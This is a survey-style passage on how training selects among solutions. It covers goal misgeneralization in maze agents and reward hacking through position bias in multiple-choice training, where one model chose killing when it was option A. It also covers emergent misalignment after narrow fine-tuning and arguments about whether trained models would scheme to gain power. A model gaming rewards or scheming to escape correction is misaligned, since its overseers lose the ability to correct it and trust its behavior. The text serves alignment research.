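The last row shows the lowest error possible for any model that adds separate values for color and shape. Reaching it requires 2,980 fitted numbers. The full model achieves about nine tenths of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training sequences, the error hardly changed. When they fitted the model only to one-stage agents, it still predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, half the error from equal probabilities.

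An agent's earlier goals matter, since a model that uses only the last goal has a third more error. The order of the goals matters much less overall. It can make a large difference to one feature in one agent, but a model that ignores order does almost as well across the whole set.

### Geometry, salience or history?

The table S describes how strongly a cross or a color influences behavior but does not explain why. Brown and Young fitted S to the agents' choices and did not measure the flatness, volume or LLC of any solution. The cross might be salient because networks that detect crosses fill more of weight space, because detecting crosses gives a stronger gradient early in training, or both.

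In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between how salient a cue is to an image classifier and the geometry of the solutions that use it. They made training sets in which color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on images where these cues disagreed. Three architectures consistently relied mainly on color across ten random initializations. To find networks that used the less popular cues, the researchers trained on images in which only the chosen cue predicted the label. On the original training data, where all four cues predicted the label, the solutions that used popular cues lay in flatter regions of the loss surface and occupied far more of weight space.

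In these classifiers, the cue that networks prefer is also the one whose solutions occupy more volume in weight space. Scimeca and colleagues attribute both to simplicity, since cues with short descriptions correspond to more weight settings. Their result makes volume a plausible explanation of salience in the mazes too. But this correlation does not show that volume determines which cue a network learns, and nobody has repeated the measurement with agents and goals.

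Salience also depends on incidental features of the images. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color outweighed shape, the opposite of Brown and Young's result. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) attributes part of this preference to how computers store images. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

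The agent receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in the red grid, the green grid or both. To an agent that uses only the green grid, a green line looks the same as the yellow line it was trained to reach. Offered a green line and a yellow gem, it will probably choose the line, as if it cared about shape. An agent that uses only the red grid will choose the gem, as if it cared about color.

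Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, many preferred the green line and others preferred the yellow gem. Nearly all remained good at reaching objects. On plain black backgrounds, the agents' choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in their choice between a yellow gem and a red line, so the color channel was an important factor but not the only one. The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one of the capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

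Brown and Young used only one seed for each training sequence, so some of their agents may have unusual preferences by chance. Averages over many agents are more reliable. They also used only one architecture and one learning algorithm, and the ranking of shapes and colors probably would not carry over to a network that processes images differently.

The persistence of early values is harder to explain by geometry alone. Two agents whose last training stage used the same object ended up with different preferences because they started that stage with different weights. They had the same architecture, kinds of mazes and reward in that stage, so every solution had the same sharpness, volume and LLC for both. If the geometry of that last task had determined the outcome, their preferences should have been similar.

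The predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how this can happen. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), but if earlier training has already brought the weights to (1, 0), the error is zero and the weights don't change. The second input is as informative as the first but has no effect on the prediction. Something similar seems to happen in the mazes. Agents usually performed worse just after Brown and Young switched the goal, then recovered quickly. In some sequences there was no drop, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal. Training puts little pressure on such an agent to learn anything else about the new object.

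Geometry may still matter in longer training runs. Brown and Young suggest that both salience and early values might matter less if training were much longer. The slow drift toward simpler solutions that Larsson analyzed might be one way this happens.

### When the correct answer is always A

Language models can learn an unintended goal from a reward that is correct in every case. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) uses 1,266 grade-school math problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set, while its position varied in the other. The reward depended on choosing the correct option and following the required format, so in the first version, choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem.

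One experiment used reinforcement learning to train ten open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on multiple-choice problems. The models were then tested on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions. After training with varied answer positions, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, chose A 33% of the time and got 67% of the problems right. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about as many as by guessing. The same change in training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 82% to 31%.

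The larger Qwen models, by contrast, kept high accuracy under the same training, although always choosing A would have earned them full reward. Size alone does not explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B is larger than Qwen2.5 7B and still ended up choosing A almost every time.

Low accuracy could also mean that training had damaged the models' ability to do arithmetic. To check this, Mishra and colleagues compared each model's written reasoning with its choice. In one example, the model correctly wrote that one juice box cost two dollars more than another, but it chose option A when the answer, 2, was option D. The table gives the share of test problems in which the models reached the right number in their reasoning but chose a wrong option. The last column gives this share after 200 more training steps with the answer in varied positions.

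| Model | Varied positions | Always A | Always A, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |

These figures come from a strict check that extracts the final number from the reasoning. When another language model instead judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer, the rates were much higher, at 43% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 66% for Qwen2.5 3B after training with the answer at A. By either measure, these models could often still do the math, so they meet Shah and colleagues' extra condition, at least on those problems. The evidence is weaker for the smallest models, whose reasoning rarely reached the right number when they chose wrongly.

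The order of training may have contributed. All the models learned first to give only a letter, then to answer and give reasoning afterward, and finally to reason before answering. In the first two stages, written reasoning could not influence the choice, but choosing A earned reward from the start. A preference for A could have formed early and left little reward to gain from using the reasoning, as in Brown and Young's third pattern. The experiment cannot confirm this because every model went through the stages in the same order.

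The preference for A sometimes spread to other subjects. On 50 exam questions about biology, logic and other topics, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 27% of the time after training with varied positions and 77% after training with the answer at A. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. With killing as option A, the model chose it in 84% of 50 samples. With the options swapped, it never chose killing, so it was responding to position rather than content. This was a single question, and most of the larger models almost never chose killing in either position.

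Retraining removed the preference for option A unevenly. Two of the Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions afterwards, and the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A. A developer who checked only the math problems could conclude that a model had lost the preference when it still showed it on other questions.

### Adding situations in which the goals differ

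The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and its substitutes require different actions. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. Randomization was less effective in a maze where they placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent, a mouse, kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

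Changing the reward without changing the training situations is not always enough to correct an agent's behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of the mouse's routes through mazes with cheese in any location, and trained a reward model on its preferences. Resuming the mouse's training in the original mazes with this new reward improved its behavior for seven of the ten region sizes they tested, but not when the cheese was always in the same corner. In those mazes, a mouse that heads for the corner also reaches the cheese, so even a reward that perfectly reflects the intended goal would not change its behavior.

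Designers often don't know which situations would separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method, which they present in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, leaves the search to an adversary. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels, which barely penalizes the corner-seeking mouse if the cheese is rarely elsewhere. Minimax training instead looks for the policy π that minimizes

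max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any distribution of levels and G is the expected regret. The adversary can respond to this mouse by choosing only levels with the cheese elsewhere, which can raise its regret to as much as 1.

The theorem states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has an expected regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels. The proof takes three steps:

1. A policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each one. The best possible policy therefore has zero regret everywhere, and the minimax optimum is zero.
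2. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε even under the adversary's worst distribution.
3. The levels that the agent meets after training also follow some distribution, and its regret there cannot exceed the worst case.

This result holds for any policy that training returns, regardless of inductive bias, as long as training gets within ε of the optimum. The bound grows in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of optimal. The theorem assumes that the adversary can use every level the agent may later meet, and that the reward is correct in all of them.

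Real training methods only approximate this adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two of them with ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels. *Robust prioritized level replay* keeps a collection of the levels in which the current policy seems to have the most regret and trains on those. *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small random changes to the levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. The researchers used either the highest reward the agent had ever earned there or an exact calculation, which is feasible only in simple environments.

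They tested these methods in three kinds of maze and varied the share of training levels that could distinguish the intended goal from the substitute. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to go to the dish instead. The third was a version of Keys and Chests.

Ordinary training led to the wrong goal in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Training for much longer in the dish maze made the mouse only slightly more robust. If only the number of distinguishing levels mattered, as it nearly does for the Bayesian learner in the free energy formula, longer training would have made up for a smaller share of them.

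In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced a cheese-seeking mouse when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The best combination, ACCEL with exact calculation of the best possible reward, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Replay with estimated rewards was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. It can repeat a useful level only after drawing it by chance, which may take too long when such levels are rare.

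The methods can select only distinguishing levels that they encounter. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could do so, ACCEL sometimes prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original training set contained no distinguishing levels.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated rewards did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent that has learned to gather keys rarely earns a high reward by luck. Because the highest reward it has earned is well below what is possible, its estimated regret is too low, and the adversary does not select the levels that would have corrected the agent. A separate agent that tries to earn as much as possible in each level could improve the estimate, but the researchers leave this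 to future work.

The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels it finds. This is easy to provide for cheese in a maze. It is much harder for the system that learned to judge computer code, because the engineer who labels the code would also mislabel any examples the adversary found that distinguish between the possible goals.

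## How does starting from a pretrained language model change which solution is found?

Developers usually *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then *fine-tune* it for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. The pretrained model can already produce many behaviors, often including several that would earn the new reward. Fine-tuning starts from its weights rather than random ones, and often needs to change them only slightly. The result therefore depends more on which solutions lie near the starting point than on which ones fill most of weight space. Starting weights also mattered for the maze agents trained from scratch, whose early goals influenced their later preferences.

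### The nearest policy that always succeeds

One way to measure nearness is to compare outputs. The KL divergence of a new policy π from a base model π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt. It is zero if both give every answer the same probability, and large if the new policy often gives answers that the base model almost never gave.

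Suppose a successful answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and there are two kinds of successful answer, A and B. The base model gives an A answer with probability 0.09 and a B answer with probability 0.01, and otherwise fails. A policy that always succeeds earns full reward however it divides its answers between A and B.

| Share of A | Share of B | KL divergence from the base model |
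|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.61 |

The nearest of these policies keeps the base model's ratio of nine to one. To see why, let S be the set of successful answers. For any policy that always succeeds,

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π₀(·|S)) − log π₀(S)

The last term is the same for all such policies. The first term is zero only if π is the base model conditioned on success, the distribution we get by drawing answers from the base model and discarding the failures. Discarding the failures leaves the odds between the remaining answers unchanged, as with Bayes' rule for a random sampler. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) extends the result to success rates below 100%. At 80%, the nearest policy gives A with probability 0.72 and B with probability 0.08.

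Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that policy gradient methods, which like REINFORCE reinforce the model's own successful answers, select the nearest policy even if the reward never refers to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues treat this kind of training as a repeated pair of steps:

1. Condition the current policy on success. This gives the nearest distribution that always succeeds.
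2. Move the policy as close to that distribution as the network allows.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the process converges to the nearest always-successful policy that the network can represent. The theorem assumes a single-step task with finitely many possible answers and a binary reward. It also assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term, and that at least one of these policies always succeeds. Finally, the errors from not fully completing the second step each time must add up to a finite total. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family.

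### Ordinary gradient steps can widen the gap

The condition on the second step matters because one ordinary gradient step does not complete that second step. Suppose a model has only three possible outputs, A, B and a failure, each with one adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If J is the probability of success, the gradient at the start raises A's score in proportion to 0.09 × (1 − J) and B's in proportion to 0.01 × (1 − J), so A's lead over B grows. B starts with 10% of the successful answers, and the nearest policy would keep that share. If we instead follow the gradient in tiny steps, B's share falls to about 1.4% by the time the model succeeds 90% of the time, and to about 0.4% at 99%.

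In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove a similar result for GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward doesn't depend on how a policy divides its probability among correct answers, but the expected gap between two of them grows at each update in proportion to the difference in their probabilities. Rare answers may also receive no reinforcement because they aren't sampled. With groups of eight, 92% of the first groups would contain no answer of kind B. When Lochab and colleagues started a small simulated policy with equal probabilities for all the correct answers, it still collapsed onto one of them because of chance differences in sampling.

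A penalty for moving away from the base model can restore the preference for the nearest policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes training that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability of every successful answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), before normalizing. With β = 0.2, the example model would succeed 94% of the time, giving A with probability 0.85 and B with probability 0.09. As β approaches zero, these probabilities approach 0.9 and 0.1.

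This works only if the network can represent the best policy. If it can't, a small β makes the success rate count for much more than keeping the base model's proportions. One of Dymetman's examples has three correct answers. One policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions, while another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With a small enough β, training selects the second. So in practice, reinforcement learning probably favors whichever kind of success was already more common in the base model, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the original odds.

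### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate answers from another source. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They then measured forgetting by testing the language model on unrelated benchmarks and the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had caused much less forgetting.

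The researchers looked for the cause in a smaller experiment. They trained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions gave perfect accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning used arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about clothing. In the language models, it explained 71%.

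The researchers also calculated which perfect labeling was nearest to the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This supports the idea that staying near the original network protects old abilities, but it also suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached the nearest policy. The experiments show that reinforcement learning ends closer to the base model than imitating arbitrary answers does, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

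In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. The benefit came from training on the model's own current answers, and supervised fine-tuning also forgot much less when it used new answers generated by the model at the start of each pass through the data. However, reinforcement learning forgot more in a simulation where the starting policy was a single bell curve. To learn 90% of the new task, it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old behavior, while supervised fine-tuning lost 0.64. When the starting policy had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact.

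The advantage may also depend on the tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that several reinforcement learning methods cause catastrophic forgetting when they train models that process images and text on a sequence of newer, more demanding tasks. It points out that a penalty on the current task keeps outputs close to the old ones only for that task's prompts, while forgetting depends on the outputs for prompts from earlier tasks.

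### Close in outputs is not close in weights

Nearness in KL divergence differs from both flatness and distance in weight space. The flat and sharp solutions of the two-weight network have zero KL divergence between them, however far apart their weights are. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Evidence that training tends to find solutions with nearby outputs therefore doesn't show that it tends to find flat minima.

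For acquired goals, the more important limitation is that the KL divergence in these results covers only the prompts used for training. In the example with A and B, the two kinds of success are different answers to the same prompt, so the base model can give one a higher probability. In the coin game, a coin-seeking policy and a right-moving one can behave identically throughout training. They are then equally near to any starting policy, so the nearest-policy theorem doesn't predict which one training finds. Any bias toward one must come from how the network's behavior in training is connected to its behavior elsewhere.

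### Are large pretrained models surrounded by solutions?

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked for nearby solutions in the weights themselves. They added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and counted how often the altered model did better on a given task. More precisely, they defined the *solution density* as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ is the pretrained weights, ε is normally distributed noise, s is the score on the task and m is the required improvement. These altered models need not fit all the training data, so they are improvements rather than training-consistent solutions in the strict sense.

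In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size. The altered models were mostly specialists. Noise that helped with mathematics could harm chemistry, and this specialization also increased with size. Gan and Isola call a neighborhood dense with such specialists a *thicket*. A thicket can coexist with a flat minimum of the pretraining loss, because that loss averages over many tasks, so gains on some can offset losses on others.

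The algorithm *RandOpt* was built to test whether the thicket was useful. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, tests them on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. This is a form of Guess and Check that starts from pretrained weights. RandOpt mostly matched or beat GRPO and PPO with the same amount of training computation. It achieved almost nothing when it started from random weights, and it did substantially worse when it used only the best copy instead of the best 50.

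Some of the gains were superficial. On grade-school math problems, a three-billion-weight model gained 19.0 percentage points because the copies correctly formatted answers the original model could already find. It gained another 12.3 points on problems the original model had answered wrongly.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced the gains without changing any weights. A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The researchers gave each copy a random list of amounts to add to these scores and used the same list for every token and every question. They then selected the best copies and let them vote as before. The table gives accuracy for a model with seven billion weights. The third column gives the accuracy of a majority vote over answers sampled from the unaltered model, with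 no selection.

| Task | Original model | Voting on ordinary samples | Noise in all weights | Random output biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% |

The output biases did about as well with 1,000 copies as the weight noise did with 5,000. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 copies, they could not distinguish the results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and the biases did better in three of the rest and worse in three. The methods are also directly linked when the changes to the weights are small. A linear approximation of how the weight noise shifts the logits correctly predicted about 90% of the changes in the model's preferred next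 token.

This removes the main practical evidence for the thicket, because RandOpt can succeed through varied answers, selection and voting, without any nearby expert in weight space. Dufour and colleagues note that their reply does not prove there are no such experts. Their language experiments also stop at seven billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola measured density in models of up to 32 billion.

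In a November 2026 follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić studied what ordinary fine-tuning changes in 18 language models. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They split the effect of this addition into an average shift, the same for every input, and a remainder that varied with the input. The average shift alone kept 85% of the improvement on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training only a single constant vector for each layer raised mean accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA.

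Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model can already do most of these tasks and that fine-tuning mainly switches it into the right state. On their account, random noise can find task experts because it sometimes pushes the model into such a state. The evidence is less one-sided than the 85% suggests, because removing the average shift from LoRA still left 61% of the improvement. The average shift also kept less of the improvement (74%) when the model had to learn an arbitrary code or lookup table that pretraining could not have taught it.

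If this account is right, fine-tuning often selects a behavior the pretrained model can already produce. Which solution it finds then depends less on the number of nearby weight settings than on which existing behaviors a small shift can activate and how widely each one applies.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far more broadly than the examples require. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only to write insecure code, and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing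 Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which most of the broad misbehavior disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course.

A model trained on risky financial advice could fit its examples narrowly, by giving bad advice about money and behaving normally otherwise, or broadly, by becoming harmful in general. The two solutions can give the same answers to the training prompts, and when they do, their KL divergence from the original model is the same on those prompts. Over all prompts, the narrow solution would be closer to the original model. Training often finds the broad solution even though closeness to the original model's outputs gives no reason to expect it.

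Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a better-behaved solution by changing how the step size varied during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the step size smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment gap among these pairs shrank as they evaluated more answers, as it would if it were mostly noise.

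These runs may have ended in the same minimum or in different minima that behave alike. Either way, the preference for the broad solution did not depend on the schedule. The runs used only one model and one dataset, and not finding the narrow solution does not show that it is absent or hard to reach by other means.

The misbehavior is broad but uneven, and the original model partly determines where it appears. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt, to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer would be. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a simpler predictor, which is how similar the original model's activations for a prompt are to those for the training data. They measured the distance of 822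 prompts from the average training prompt. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether this effect comes from a general "bad character" inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of activation directions that exist before fine-tuning and that four unrelated training domains share. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. This is causal evidence that fine-tuning reuses something already present, but it comes from a single model. Li and colleagues found that the relevant directions were similar for datasets of medical and financial advice but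 nearly unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned. There may therefore be several broad solutions near the pretrained model, and the format of the data may help determine which one fine-tuning finds.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. If training simply tended toward the solution "be harmful", the same harmful content should have led to it about equally often in either format.

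In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues reported another effect of superficial features in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples were enough to make the misaligned model behave well, and it stayed aligned when the risky advice returned. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. This counts against a stable preference for the aligned state, but not against emergent misalignment itself, which they still reproduced.

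Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which kinds of misbehavior they showed. A comparison of overall rates, such as the one in the step-size experiment, could therefore miss a change from one misaligned solution to another.

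Changing the data can also lead training to the narrow solution. The experiments in *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* added strange system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to examples of bad behavior. The resulting models misbehaved on the subject of the training data or whenever the strange prompt was present, but were less misaligned elsewhere.

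## Does counting possible goals show that a trained model is likely to scheme?

Changing the test is enough to discover that a mouse runs to the corner or that a language model always chooses option A. It might not be enough if the model understood how its developers train and test it, because it could then do well on every test it recognized while pursuing some other goal. *Scheming* means performing well in training in order to gain power later for other ends. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people, understands its situation, and has learned long real-world tasks by standard methods. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of their disagreement is about whether the number of goals that fit the training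 record is evidence of which goal training will produce.

### From many goals to a likely schemer

Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for getting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Four kinds of model would earn high reward. The first wants gold coins in the episode, as its designers intended. The second wants something that almost always comes with the coins, and the third wants the reward itself. The fourth is a schemer that wants, say, as many paperclips as possible over all time. It collects coins because it expects good performance to give it more power to make paperclips later, perhaps by keeping training from changing its goal.

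The *counting argument* runs as follows:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, such as paperclips, staples or happiness.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, SGD will therefore probably produce a schemer.

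The second premise holds only if scheming is a good strategy. If training would change the model's goal anyway, or if the model had little chance of ever gaining power, scheming would achieve little. Carlsmith thinks scheming might well be a good strategy for gaining power but gives reasons it might not be.

The step from 3 to 4 is harder to defend. Carlsmith's *strict counting argument* treats every high-reward model as equally likely. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob ate. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91%. If we instead know nothing about Bob's taste and treat the two cuisines as equally likely, it is 50%. SGD may likewise find one class of models more often than another, regardless of how many models each class contains.

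Carlsmith therefore relies on a *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids them. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled but finds it persuasive.

Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, training might easily overcome that advantage. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset the difference, and Carlsmith notes that a large training run may have more than a million. But a step can rule out schemers only if something distinguishes them from non-schemers, such as lower reward or an inductive bias against them. If both kinds of model act identically throughout training, the reward may provide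 no information about which kind the developers have, even after a million steps.

### Why training might stop correcting the goal

In 2020, Mark Xu made the related argument that most models that pursue any given objective probably do so for the sake of something else, because a capable model pursues many things, most of them only as means. Xu compares three people who do what God wants. Jesus wants the same things as God, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal wants to go to heaven. Only one set of values matches God's exactly, but anyone with Pascal's beliefs about God could have Pascal's motive.

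Xu also argued, without relying on counting, that SGD itself favors deceptive models. If a model's goal already leads to the right action in 99% of cases, correcting it can improve only the remaining 1%, so the correction is slow. Meanwhile, SGD keeps improving the model's knowledge of the world, including the training process, because that knowledge helps with almost everything. Once the model knows enough to perform well on purpose, whatever its goal, correcting the goal no longer improves performance.

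Brown and Young's maze agents show a similar effect without any scheming. An agent that already pursued a new object for its color learned little about the object's shape. But Xu's conclusion depends on whether the model first acquires the intended goal or an understanding of training. Carlsmith points out that until the model has that understanding, training penalizes any long-term goal that leads it to sacrifice reward. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about both human wishes and machine learning, so it is hard to say whether a language model would acquire the goal or the understanding first.

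### The same argument predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that an argument of the same form leads to a false conclusion. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that *overfits* (fits the training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on other inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so by this argument SGD should select one that overfits.

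Belrose and Pope work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10⁴³⁰'¹⁰⁰'⁸²⁸ functions from pairs to sums. After 992 training examples, about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ of them still fit. The share of these that gets more than half of the other pairs right was too small for their software to compute, but a rough estimate is one in 10¹⁸⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalize. The argument also implies that wider networks should do worse, because they can compute more functions, but they usually do better.

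Experiments with poisoned losses showed that networks that overfit exist near the ones SGD finds, so SGD's failure to find them is not because they are out of reach. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does not sample anything close to uniformly from the functions that fit the training data.

In their view, the mistake is the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if nothing favors one over another. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. That chance depends on how one divides up the possible chords.

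| What is drawn uniformly | Chance of a longer chord |
|---|---|
| The two endpoints on the circle | 1⁄3 |
| The chord's distance from the center | 1⁄2 |
| The chord's midpoint within the circle | 1⁄4 |

Each method is uniform over a different quantity, and we can't tell which method is correct because the question doesn't specify how the chord is drawn. For a trained model, the corresponding information is how training selects weights.

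*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers actually train models. One reader replied that goals friendly to humans would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable measure. The author answered that this counts measures instead of goals, and gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce legs. Evolution produced legs anyway, because it does not draw sequences at random.

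### Can one count goals at all?

Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. The counting argument is most natural if a model has a planner and a separate "goal slot" that could hold one goal as easily as another. They instead expect training to produce a collection of habits triggered by different situations, which people may then describe as a goal.

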